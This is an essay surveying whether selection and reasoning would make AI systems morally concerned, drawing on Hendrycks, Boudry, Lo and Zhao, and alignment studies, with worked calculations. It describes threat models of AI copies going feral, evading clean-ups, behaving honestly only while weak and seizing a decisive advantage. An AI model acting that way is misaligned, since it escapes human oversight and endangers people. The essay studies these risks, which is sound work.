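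If the only groups are altruists and people who care about the short term, and the altruists always propagate faster by some fixed margin, their share approaches 100%. Crawford reports that altruists who start at 1%, with a propagation rate 0.1 a year higher, reach 5% of the population within seven years. By his own equation, it takes about 16.5 years, though their share still approaches 100% eventually. Reaching 5% in seven years would require an advantage of about 0.24 a year. His figures for an advantage of 0.5 a year are correct, with altruists reaching about 10% after five years and 60% after ten.

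He then adds a group of fanatics. Altruists start with 1% of the population and a propagation rate of 1.5, fanatics with 0.2% and a rate of 1.8, and the short-term majority with 98.8% and a rate of 1. At first both small groups gain share, because the average rate is barely above 1. The fanatics overtake the altruists after about 5.4 units of time, when each group has a little over 11%. The altruists keep gaining share from the majority until the average rate reaches their own 1.5, at about 8.4 units. By then they have just over 20% of the population and the fanatics have about half. After that the altruists' share shrinks, and by about 21 units it is back to 1%.

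Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an edge forever. He gives an example in which the altruists win even though some fanatical group is always spreading faster. The altruists start with 5% of the population and spread at a steady rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% each and take turns spreading at a rate of 2 while the other nine spread at 0.8. After each group has had one turn, its average rate is only 0.92, and the altruists make up about 95% of the population. A movement that spreads rapidly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards can therefore lose to one that grows steadily.

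So the case against Christiano depends on long-run average rates, which nobody knows. Crawford thinks fear and uncertainty help fanatics recruit, and he notes that a ruthless group can have influence far out of proportion to its size. But altruists may be better at forming accurate beliefs and more willing to compromise. He concludes that there is no principled way to put a probability on the outcome.

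Another of Crawford's objections is harder for Christiano to answer. Even without fanatics, altruists who care about the long run may have less influence over it than people who don't. Their concern gives them more reason to worry that a drastic step, such as building a dangerous AI or permanently fixing their values, will go wrong, and that they would reject their present values after more thought. Someone interested only in the next few years has fewer reasons to hesitate, and can still change the distant future by accident. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

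### Values that cannot wait

Christiano's argument applies best to values about what to do with resources once you have them. An agent that wants to fund art in a thousand years can compete as hard as any other until then, but one that refuses to lie, steal or hurt anyone has to keep to that while it competes. Moral concern includes both kinds of value, and the second kind puts an agent at a competitive disadvantage.

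Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made a pessimistic forecast along these lines in 2023. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) sets out his reasoning before criticising it. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Companies build different models, unsuccessful ones disappear from the market, and developers base new models on successful old ones. In his view, competition between firms and between armies will also push people to hand more decisions to AI, until AI systems design their own successors and produce new generations in minutes.

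He expected this process to favour selfish systems, meaning those whose conduct spreads their own traits at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. For example, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has every option open to an AI told never to break it, plus some profitable illegal ones, so he expected it to do better overall. This follows only if the less scrupulous AI accurately judges its chances of getting caught and the penalties are weak. If detection is likely and punishment severe, using most of the extra options would leave it worse off.

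In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Jim Buhler applies similar reasoning to the settlement of space. Agents whose values are better suited to expansion should end up controlling more territory. Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilisation, where groups compete for influence, from selection between civilisations, where the more expansive ones take more of the universe. He thinks there is much more room for selection within a civilisation, unless its values lock in early, which would leave only selection between civilisations.

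Buhler considers Christiano's point, which he calls "convergent preemptive colonization", that agents with gentle values could settle space first and act on those values later. He cites Carl Shulman, who argued in 2012 that agents who want as many happy lives as possible would expand almost as eagerly as agents who want only to expand. But Buhler doubts that agents who care about suffering can wait. Rapid expansion may lead to wars with other expanding powers, and it may involve creating minds that are useful for some task but suffer. An agent that wants to prevent these things has to slow down and plan for them, while a rival that values pleasure but is indifferent to suffering does not.

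Buhler himself says it is close to trivial that such an effect exists. The hard question is how strong it is. If caring about suffering lowers a group's annual growth rate by one percentage point, a group that starts with 99% of all resources falls to half in about 460 years. If it lowers the rate by a hundredth of a point, the same fall takes about 46,000 years. A commenter on Buhler's post added that the advantage of greater ambition may have a limit, because if even mildly ambitious civilisations can spread at nearly the speed of light, extremely ambitious ones can hardly spread any faster.

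Restraint may also help a civilisation expand. A civilisation that hopes to keep growing after it meets others can try to eliminate them or live alongside them, and only living alongside them can leave both sides better off. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive societies tend to destroy themselves once they have sufficiently terrible weapons, so those that survive long enough to settle the galaxy would be the least inclined to conquer it. Nobody has observed a second civilisation, so this is speculation from a single example and a poor basis for confidence in either direction.

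### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that selection does not always produce selfishness. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they leave, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet most dogs are friendly to people, because breeders chose the friendly ones. In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the same argument, Boudry (2025) calls an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes and regains control. House cats are somewhere in between, since most choose their own mates.

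AI systems are still domesticated by this standard. People decide which models to train, release and withdraw, and they mostly want helpful ones. Boudry argues that a ruthless market need not change that, because firms can compete to satisfy customers who want safe products. Airlines, for example, compete hard, and flying has become much safer. States at war would want machines that are deadly but don't turn on their owners.

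Other features of AI development make it less like evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich point out that engineers can redesign a system from scratch, and that firms copy ideas from one another's models. Lines of descent mix, and small inherited differences matter less than they do among animals.

Safety affects which airlines succeed because passengers notice plane crashes and investigators can usually explain them. A buyer of AI services may never notice that a system misled somebody else, so the aviation comparison is weaker than it looks. When people guide selection, it also produces what they reward, which may differ from what they want. People wrote the rules of the simulated market that charged only for length, for example, and selection there still made the answers less accurate.

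In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish, much as Boudry does, between a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment. They worry more than Boudry about moving from the first to the second. An early example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, along with programs that exploited the parasites.

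In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses a less clear-cut case, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves to produce new agents and the better coders get more chances to do so. Müller and colleagues see it as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because humans chose the programming tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. The critics also argue that nobody is really in charge when thousands of users copy and modify openly available models. Boudry answers that nobody was in charge of medieval crop breeding either. Thousands of farmers produced variety by selecting their own plants for their own reasons.

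Boudry's opponents' best argument is that developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans control other animals. A breeder, by contrast, can improve a cow's milk without making the cow harder to control. Boudry responds that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to manage. But a chess program only chooses moves, and developers now want systems that act on their own in the world. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that developers can test only how a system behaves, and that no practical amount of testing will reliably reveal a rare catastrophic failure.

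At present, an AI system has many copies because people choose to run it. Both sides agree that this domestication would turn into blind selection if systems copied themselves with inherited variations, and if the number of copies depended on what each system could get for itself, such as computing power, money or places to hide. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this isn't evolution yet, though it would make the transition possible. Boudry himself expects some systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice.

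Efforts to remove feral AI copies would also select for copies that are hard to detect. Suppose that one feral copy in a million is hard to detect, that each clean-up destroys 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the hard-to-detect ones, and that the population then regrows. Each clean-up multiplies the ratio of hard-to-detect copies to ordinary ones by fifty, so after four clean-ups they outnumber the ordinary copies by about six to one. Boudry expects an arms race that neither side finally wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's release on *Evolvable AI*. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) reply that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become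 capable of evolving.

### Helpfulness as insurance

If humans keep only partial control, AI systems might compete with one another while still needing people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this situation. In the model, each copy of an AI either spends resources on helping humans or uses them all to multiply. Helping makes humans better off and so better able to support AI, but that support benefits every AI lineage, including those that never help. A lineage that helps therefore has fewer resources for multiplying than one that doesn't.

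Lo and Zhao find that helping can still spread if it works as insurance. Copies of the same model share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can stop them all. If people then restart only the copies that helped them, a lineage with some helpful copies survives.

In a simplified example, each selfish copy becomes two and each helpful copy remains one in four years out of five. In the fifth year everything fails, and humans restore only the helpful copies. A purely selfish lineage grows sixteenfold and then disappears, while a purely helpful one never grows. If 40% of the copies help each year, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 in each good year and shrinks to 40% of its size in the bad one. Over five years it grows by a factor of about 2.6, which is more than any other proportion would achieve.

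If more than a third of the selfish copies also come back, the best proportion of helpful copies is zero, whether people restored the selfish ones by mistake or they recovered without human help. Lo and Zhao derive both limits in general form: humans have to be accurate enough in choosing which copies to restore, and AI has to remain dependent enough on being restored.

Selection can undermine both conditions. A lineage may do better by investing in its own recovery than by helping people. Even without that, the AI population may grow until each system's share of the limited human help is too small to matter. People may also stop checking which systems deserve restoring, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. And even if some helpfulness survives, it may be less than humans need. The model simplifies a great deal, particularly in how it treats human population growth,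 but it makes fairly precise the worry that competition rewards treating humans well only while they are useful.

### One endpoint or several

According to Christiano's argument, the patient end up with nearly everything from almost any starting point. But selection doesn't favor some patient groups over others, so their starting proportions persist. If Crawford's fanatics had the same propagation rate as his altruists, the altruists would finish with five-sixths of the population and the fanatics with one-sixth, because they started with 1% and 0.2%. Swapping the starting shares would reverse the result. So if selection ignores values, the outcome depends heavily on whose values the first long-range planners have.

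In Crawford's original figures, propagation rates are constant, so the group that propagates fastest always wins, and its starting share affects only how long this takes. If the altruists start with 50% of the population instead of 1%, the fanatics overtake them after about 18 units of time instead of about 5.4. Starting shares can determine the winner only if propagation rates depend on how common each group is, as they did for tit-for-tat.

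Hendrycks describes a tendency that people could resist. He recommends designing AI systems' motivations carefully and building institutions that reward cooperation, which would be pointless if every starting point led to selfish AI. The selection within a civilisation that Buhler describes also stops if values lock in before it has had time to take effect. Boudry agrees with Müller's group that the result depends on who controls reproduction, and they disagree mainly about how secure human control is.

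It is less clear whether good early breeding would have any effect after people lost control. A commenter on Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs keep many of the traits breeders gave them, and are still more likely to lick people than bite them. In Lo and Zhao's model, however, alignment established under human control gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless people continue to reward it. When AI can grow without human help, the model can also develop in either of two directions. A larger human population can restore more systems, which makes helping people more worthwhile and lets the population grow further, while a shrinking population gives AI less and less reason to help.

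## Whether reasoning leads different minds to the same values

Selection changes which values are common without changing anybody's mind. Two AI systems that start with different values might also converge through reasoning, with both arriving at moral concern even if neither gains anything from it.

The best-known version of this argument is about people. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, which carries you further than you meant to go. He told how Thomas Hobbes opened Euclid at a theorem he thought impossible, traced the proof back through the earlier theorems, and ended up convinced. Singer thought ethics works similarly. A person who defends his conduct to his neighbours can't just say that it benefits him, because each of them could say the same. He has to offer reasons they could accept, which means counting their interests alongside his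 own. Eventually someone asks why the next village counts for less, and then why foreigners and animals do.

Henry Sidgwick found a gap in this kind of argument a century earlier. An egoist who claims that his happiness is good from everyone's point of view has to explain why other people's happiness isn't good too. But if he claims only that he wants to be happy, he doesn't contradict himself. Singer's escalator argument starts with someone who has to justify himself to others, and an AI powerful enough to ignore people might never have to do that.

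Steven Pinker gathered historical evidence for the escalator in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Homicide rates in Europe fell by a factor of ten to fifty from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. Governments abolished slavery and judicial torture, and later movements won rights for women, racial minorities and children. Pinker linked the more recent changes to a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade, since people who reason abstractly may more easily consider a situation from someone else's position. But reason was only one of the five causes he identified. Two of the others, strong states and trade, work mainly through punishment and reward, so they support Hall's argument more than Singer's.

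### Other explanations of moral progress

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse offer three explanations of modern moral change that don't involve reasoning towards the truth. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. Or industrial economies may reward tolerant societies, in which case the trend could end once human labour has no economic value. Countries may also have conformed to one another's values to make trade easier and war less likely. The Mormon church similarly gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

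They also observe that many groups won better treatment by demanding it, which animals cannot do. Factory farming did not exist in 1900. Half a century after Singer's *Animal Liberation* argued against it, people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. A defender of the escalator view can reply that reasoning changes values slowly, and that AI systems would think faster than people do.

Human values may not even be converging. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the World Values Survey, in which countries tend to shift in the same direction as they industrialise. Using the same survey, Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev found in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) that countries' values had moved further apart since 1981, especially on tolerance and self-expression. Both findings could be true if rich countries are changing first, but it is a guess that the others will follow.

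### Can intelligence go with any goal?

The usual objection to applying the escalator to AI is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An agent can use these skills to cure diseases or to count grains of sand, and getting better at them gives it no reason to switch goals.

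If a sand-counting AI predicts that moral reflection would make it care about people, it can also predict that it would then count less sand. By its present standards, it therefore has a reason to keep its goal and avoid reflecting. Bostrom allows exceptions, since an agent might make honouring its promises a final goal so that others will trust it, or might want from the start to become more compassionate.

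The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely each one is. It could still be true if companies that train AI on human writing nearly always produced systems with roughly human values.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that people who use orthogonality to predict catastrophe rely on two meanings of intelligence. A system that only finds means to an end takes its goal as given, but one general enough to outthink humanity in every field should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. That seems right, but the system would need a standard for judging the goal, and if its only standard is the goal itself, it will judge the goal worth pursuing.

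In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) connected this question to a dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that values are independent of rationality, so a perfectly rational being could want anything. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings this kind of rationality, machines that design ever more intelligent machines would produce what Chalmers calls a morality explosion. People would also find it harder to set the values of later systems, which might reject their predecessors' values as irrational. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain.

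Bostrom thinks his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but a strong enough desire could override them, or a highly intelligent system might never form them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, yet the man could still be brilliant at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) adds that Kant's argument would apply only to agents with conscious goals and plans, and that a machine could be extremely effective without them.

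Kant's route from intelligence to moral concern requires that moral truths exist, that advanced minds find them, and that those minds act on them. Someone who gave each of these claims a 70% chance, assuming the previous ones were true, should give all three together about a 34% chance. Even if all three are true, the moral truths might not favour humans. Chalmers points out that if an AI valued people only as one case of conscious or intelligent life, human survival would be uncertain.

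*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes language models that choose actions they judge to be wrong. Asking two such models to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices back towards their own judgments more than a non-moral task of the same length did. Reasoning can therefore help a model act on its judgment, but according to the study, whether a model does so at all depends on how developers train it after it has learned to predict text.

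### Why agreement on the best outcome may fail

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to agree on what makes the future good and then pursue it, even with superintelligent advisers. If there are moral truths, most people will probably find them strange, and few will want what they require. If believing a moral claim is enough to motivate people, they may prefer not to learn the truth; if it isn't, they may learn the truth and carry on as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people already respond in both ways to arguments for giving more to charity.

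If there are no such truths, people can still ask what they would want after careful reflection. But they would start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which kinds of brain or computer produce happiness most efficiently and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has had yet.

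The fact that people agree now is weak evidence that they will agree later, because almost everyone wants health and wealth, whatever else they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, but they might not be after a hundred miles.

Greater wealth might make people more altruistic once they have satisfied most of their selfish wants, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

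These arguments assume that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one. Someone who would be satisfied with a future in which nobody starves or lives in fear needs far less agreement about values. Two AI systems could disagree completely about which experiences are best and still both refuse to kill people.

The same assumption leads MacAskill and Moorhouse to doubt the common view that humans would agree with one another after enough reflection but AIs would not join them. In their Forethought essay, they consider this less plausible than either broad agreement or almost none. They argue that shared human preferences are too vague to bring everyone to the same narrow target, so such agreement would have to come from something in the arguments or in experience, which would probably influence AIs too.

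### Trade between moral views

People who never agree on values can still make bargains, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls moral trade. Suppose Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. Bob could start recycling in exchange for Annie not littering, and both would think the world was better for it. Groups could trade in the same way. People with ordinary moral views might be content with an excellent civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority of utilitarians might want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings. If the minority got all the other galaxies, both groups would have nearly everything they wanted.

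Trade is harder when both sides want as much as they can get of the same resources. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each controls half of the resources. Working separately, each achieves 50% of what it could with all of them. Both groups would do better by pooling their resources if a shared society could produce 90% of the possible bliss and 90% of the possible wisdom, but worse if it could produce only 40% of each. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such compromises to achieve little when each side's ideal is very specific.

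Threats could make things worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over resources. People with more moral concern can be threatened in more ways and may be less willing to make threats themselves. If only a few people hold power, there may also be nobody to bargain for the right moral view. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be. Considerations like these have raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

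Trade can protect those who have nothing to offer if someone with resources cares about them. A few AI systems with moral concern could in principle pay indifferent ones to leave humans alone, but they would need enough power to make the offer and some way to enforce the deal.

### Whether AI models' values are growing alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models come to want similar things as they become more capable. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. For each model, they then gave every outcome an average score μ and a variance σ² that best fitted its choices, using the formula

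P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes' scores differ by 1 and each has a variance of 1/2, for example, the model should prefer the higher-scoring outcome 84% of the time.

Models that did better on a general knowledge test gave the outcomes scores that were closer to one another's. But their values were not always admirable. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. More capable models were less favourable to gaining power by coercion, which is more reassuring.

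Measurement noise could explain some of the growing similarity. Smaller models answered less consistently, and noise makes two sets of preferences look less alike than they are. If two models' true scores have a correlation of 0.9, but half the variation in each set of measured scores is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.45. If the noise falls to 5%, the measured correlation will rise to about 0.86, even though neither model's values have changed.

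Results from later studies are more mixed. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested 16 models and did not confirm that larger models have more coherent preferences, though it notes that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable when the experimenters changed the context of its work, but the rates at which it traded one outcome for another changed by large factors.

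It is also unclear whether models are approaching human values. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance between models' moral judgments and human ones by about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance takes almost a thousandfold increase. However, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the most capable models clustered around a single value profile some distance from the human average, while smaller models were more scattered. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that size made no systematic difference in three families of models.

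### Shared reasoning or shared training data

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' values become more alike because developers train them on much the same text. If shared reasoning were the cause, models should agree more when they reason longer before answering, particularly on questions that human writers have not settled.

Madur (2026) tested something close to this in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* by giving five models 100 moral scenarios, with and without a mode in which they reason before answering. Agreement between the models was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without reasoning, all five agreed on 79 scenarios. They split on the other 21, many of which also divide philosophers, such as whether to torture a suspect to find a bomb.

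On the 21 disputed scenarios, reasoning raised the average number of pairs of models in agreement from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. It also led one of the five models to dissent in four scenarios on which they had been unanimous. Madur selected the disputed scenarios because the models disagreed about them the first time, so random variation alone would produce some movement in both directions. He regards the effect as suggestive at most. One of the models averaged only 33 tokens of reasoning per answer, a few sentences at best, so the experiment is weak evidence of what long reflection would do. Madur also warns that the models had almost certainly read about the classic scenarios and may have memorised the standard answers.

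Other results suggest that training explains some of the agreement between models. In the *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), models from the same developer agreed on 77% of questions, compared with 72% for models from different developers. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models agreed with one another on 91% of moral labels, more than the 88% among human annotators, but that models and humans based their judgments on different grounds.

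Debates between models don't settle the question either. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that when debates ended in consensus, the values the models appealed to had become 30% to 60% more similar. But the rules of the debate also affected the models' judgments, which suggests that the strength of the arguments wasn't the only influence on the outcome.

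A stronger test would change the training data without changing the model's ability to reason. This is conceivable with models trained only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1930. The paper uses Talkie to study how people today think about the past. Researchers could instead ask such a model to reason at length about colonial rule or the treatment of women, and see whether its views moved towards those of models trained on modern text.

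*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) suggests where such a model might start. It describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918, one of which produced the antisemitic stereotypes of the time when prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question". Models that small can hardly reason, so this shows only that the data supply the starting point. Even if a larger model reasoned its way out of such prejudices, it would have had help from critics of slavery, empire and antisemitism, who were all in print well before 1918.

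### What convergence would leave to people

If every capable mind eventually reasoned its way to moral concern, the values people gave the first AI systems would affect the final outcome no more than the first draw does in the urn whose proportions always return to one half. Early choices would matter mainly for whether anyone survived to see the agreement, and for what happened to people and other beings in the meantime. That could be a long time, and later agreement would not compensate those who had suffered before it.

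Most versions of convergence that people defend are weaker than the claim that reasoning leads all minds to the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss what would happen under reasonably good conditions, which an early lock-in could rule out. An AI that protected its goals by refusing to reflect on them could delay agreement indefinitely. If minds agree only when they start out fairly close to one another, or only when they already want to do what is right, then the people who train the first powerful systems will help decide whether those systems ever begin the kind of reasoning that Singer compares to an escalator.

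## Whether catastrophe could come before selection has worked

Competition and reasoning both take time. Conn (2016) replied to Chorost in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from AI. Conn allowed that Chorost's prediction of increasingly moral AI might be completely accurate, but wrote that Chorost had not explained how people would survive a superintelligent system during its early, violent stages.

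The timing objection, that catastrophe could come before selection has worked, is compatible with everything Hall, Chorost and Singer claim about the long run. Selection can spread moral concern among AI systems only if the systems differ in how much they have, situations that test it recur, and failures are survivable, so that better systems can replace worse ones. Flying, for example, became safer partly because investigators could study each crash before thousands of other flights took off. Systems with a harmful trait leave fewer successors only after the trait has done damage, so selection can't prevent damage that ends the process the first time it happens.

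So moral concern has to become common among powerful AI systems before any system without it is both able and inclined to do irreversible harm. Even if the arguments for convergence are right that moral concern will eventually become common, it may not do so in time.

A defender of Hall could answer that a system disposed to seize power would probably also cheat its trading partners, and would lose business long before it could seize anything. This answer assumes that systems behave the same way when weak as when strong. But in the example of a player who can eliminate its partner, attacking was worthwhile only if the attacker had a good chance of winning. A system that calculated in the same way would deal honestly while it was weak, and competition would reward it for doing so.

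Another of Chorost's reasons for calm was that a superintelligent mind would need time and resources to invent technologies capable of destroying humanity. Conn agreed, but thought that a system smarter than people might do this without their realising. If people didn't notice, the delay wouldn't protect them.

### A winner ends the contest

Competition can also end without anyone dying. An AI system, or a company or state that controls one, has a decisive advantage if it is powerful enough to overcome all the others combined. It can then no longer lose business to rivals or be punished, so if it lacked moral concern when it won, competition will not lead it to develop any.

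Crawford leaves this possibility out of his model of altruists and fanatics. He assumes for most of his paper that nobody can lock in their values, partly because AI powerful enough to allow it may take a long time to develop. Hall recognised that an early edge could undo the pressure to cooperate, but he expected that "no one person, group, or even school of thought" would control the decade in which AI overtook people.

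Whether he was right depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and the amount of useful work each developer's systems can do doubles every year. The leader's systems can then do about 1.4 times as much as the rival's. If the amount doubles every two months instead, the leader's systems can do eight times as much. Faster progress can therefore turn a modest lead into a large one even if the rival stays six months behind. The rival might still catch up by copying the leader's methods, and an eightfold lead might not be enough to overcome every opponent.

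### The race as a calculation

The replicator equation gives a rough estimate of how long selection takes. Suppose 1% of AI systems have moral concern, and that this gives them a growth advantage of s per year over the rest. By the same calculation as in the example of the patient investors, the share with moral concern reaches half after ln(99)/s years, or about 4.6/s. That is about 46 years if s is 0.1 and 9.2 years if s is 0.5.

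Now add a constant risk h of irreversible catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through t years is e^(−ht), so the chance that moral concern reaches half of all systems before any catastrophe is

P = 99^(−h/s)

For systems that start at 10% instead of 1%, the 99 becomes a 9.

| Growth advantage (s) | Yearly risk (h) | Chance of reaching half from 1% | Chance of reaching half from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
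| 0.1 | 1% | 63% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 91% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 63% | 80% |

The chance of success depends only on the ratio of h to s, which is why 63% appears twice in the third column. Software copies itself much faster than animals breed, but this speed helps only if it raises the rate of selection by a larger factor than it raises the danger. If selection runs ten times faster but AI systems also get ten times as many chances a year to do irreversible harm, h and s both rise tenfold and the chance of success stays the same.

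The last column shows that the starting share can matter a great deal even when selection always leads to the same endpoint. With a growth advantage of 0.1 and a yearly risk of 5%, starting at 10% instead of 1% more than triples the chance of reaching that endpoint before a catastrophe. The people who build the first systems would then have a large influence on whether selection finishes, but none on where it ends if it does.

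Half may not be enough, since a single powerful system could cause a catastrophe. Getting from 1% to 99% takes twice as long as getting from 1% to 50%, so the chance of success is the square of the figure in the table. A 63% chance becomes 40%, and a 10% chance becomes 1%.

The risk may also fall as selection proceeds, as it would if it were proportional to the share of systems without moral concern. Most of the danger would then come at the beginning, when nearly every system lacks the trait. In the worst case in the table, the chance of reaching half without a catastrophe would be 14%, compared with 10% under a constant risk. The chance of moral concern becoming universal without a catastrophe would be 10%, whereas under a constant risk it would approach zero.

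The risk could instead grow with the systems' abilities. If it is only 0.1% a year for the first ten years and 5% a year after that, a trait with an advantage of 0.5 has a 99% chance of reaching half before a catastrophe, because it gets there before the risk rises. A trait with an advantage of 0.1 takes 46 years, 36 of them at the higher risk, so its chance is only 16%. This is an argument for completing the selection while systems are still weak, although weak systems also have the most reason to behave well whatever they care about.

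Nobody knows s or h. If Hendrycks is right that competition favours selfish systems, s is negative and moral concern never reaches half. We would learn h only slowly from experience. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 61% if it is 5%, so they would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

### Reasons to expect more time

Hall gave one of the earlier detailed arguments that people would have years to react. He was answering the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which rapid self-improvement produces a superhuman AI without a conscience almost overnight. Hall thought somebody would almost certainly build such an AI, probably within two decades of 2007, but he doubted that it would arrive suddenly. He argued that only the ten or so largest supercomputers of the time could have run an AI of roughly human ability, that a human takes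 about a decade to become an expert, and that the first versions of any program are slow and full of errors.

He also thought that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not computer science researchers or even programmers". An AI that did become a computer scientist would add one more scientist to a field already trying to improve AI. Progress would visibly accelerate only when the combined effort of AI systems rivalled that of the human researchers.

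One of Hall's main reasons for expecting a decade no longer holds. Programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems did well. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* describes data from Anthropic in which its models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks, though they complete none entirely on their own. Developers can also run many copies of a capable model at once, so an AI scientist could add more than one scientist to the field. Hall's forecast of a decade could still be right, because he counted it from the first genuinely general AI able to improve itself, and people disagree about whether that exists yet.

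The philosopher David Thorstad offers more general doubts. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His target includes a model of Nick Bostrom's in which an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by about 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures follow if an AI's intelligence I, starting at 1, grows according to

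dI/dt = kI(1 + I), with k = ln(2)/18 per month

The I inside the brackets is the AI's contribution to the design work, and the 1 is a constant contribution from people. The I outside the brackets means improvements get easier as intelligence rises. Without this outer I, growth would be exponential and far slower. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

Thorstad thinks improvements usually get harder. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in chip making fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so chip makers had to greatly increase their spending to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms, also make improvement harder. And intelligence may grow much more slowly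 than the computing power behind it, since exponential increases in computing have typically brought only linear gains at chess, Go or weather prediction.

He adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work as much as they like but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. Energy supply, mining and factory construction are likely slow steps, since nobody could make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. Because the hypothesis requires so much, he puts the burden of proof on its defenders. He called their growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper, but "undersupported" in the abstract of the journal version (Thorstad 2024).

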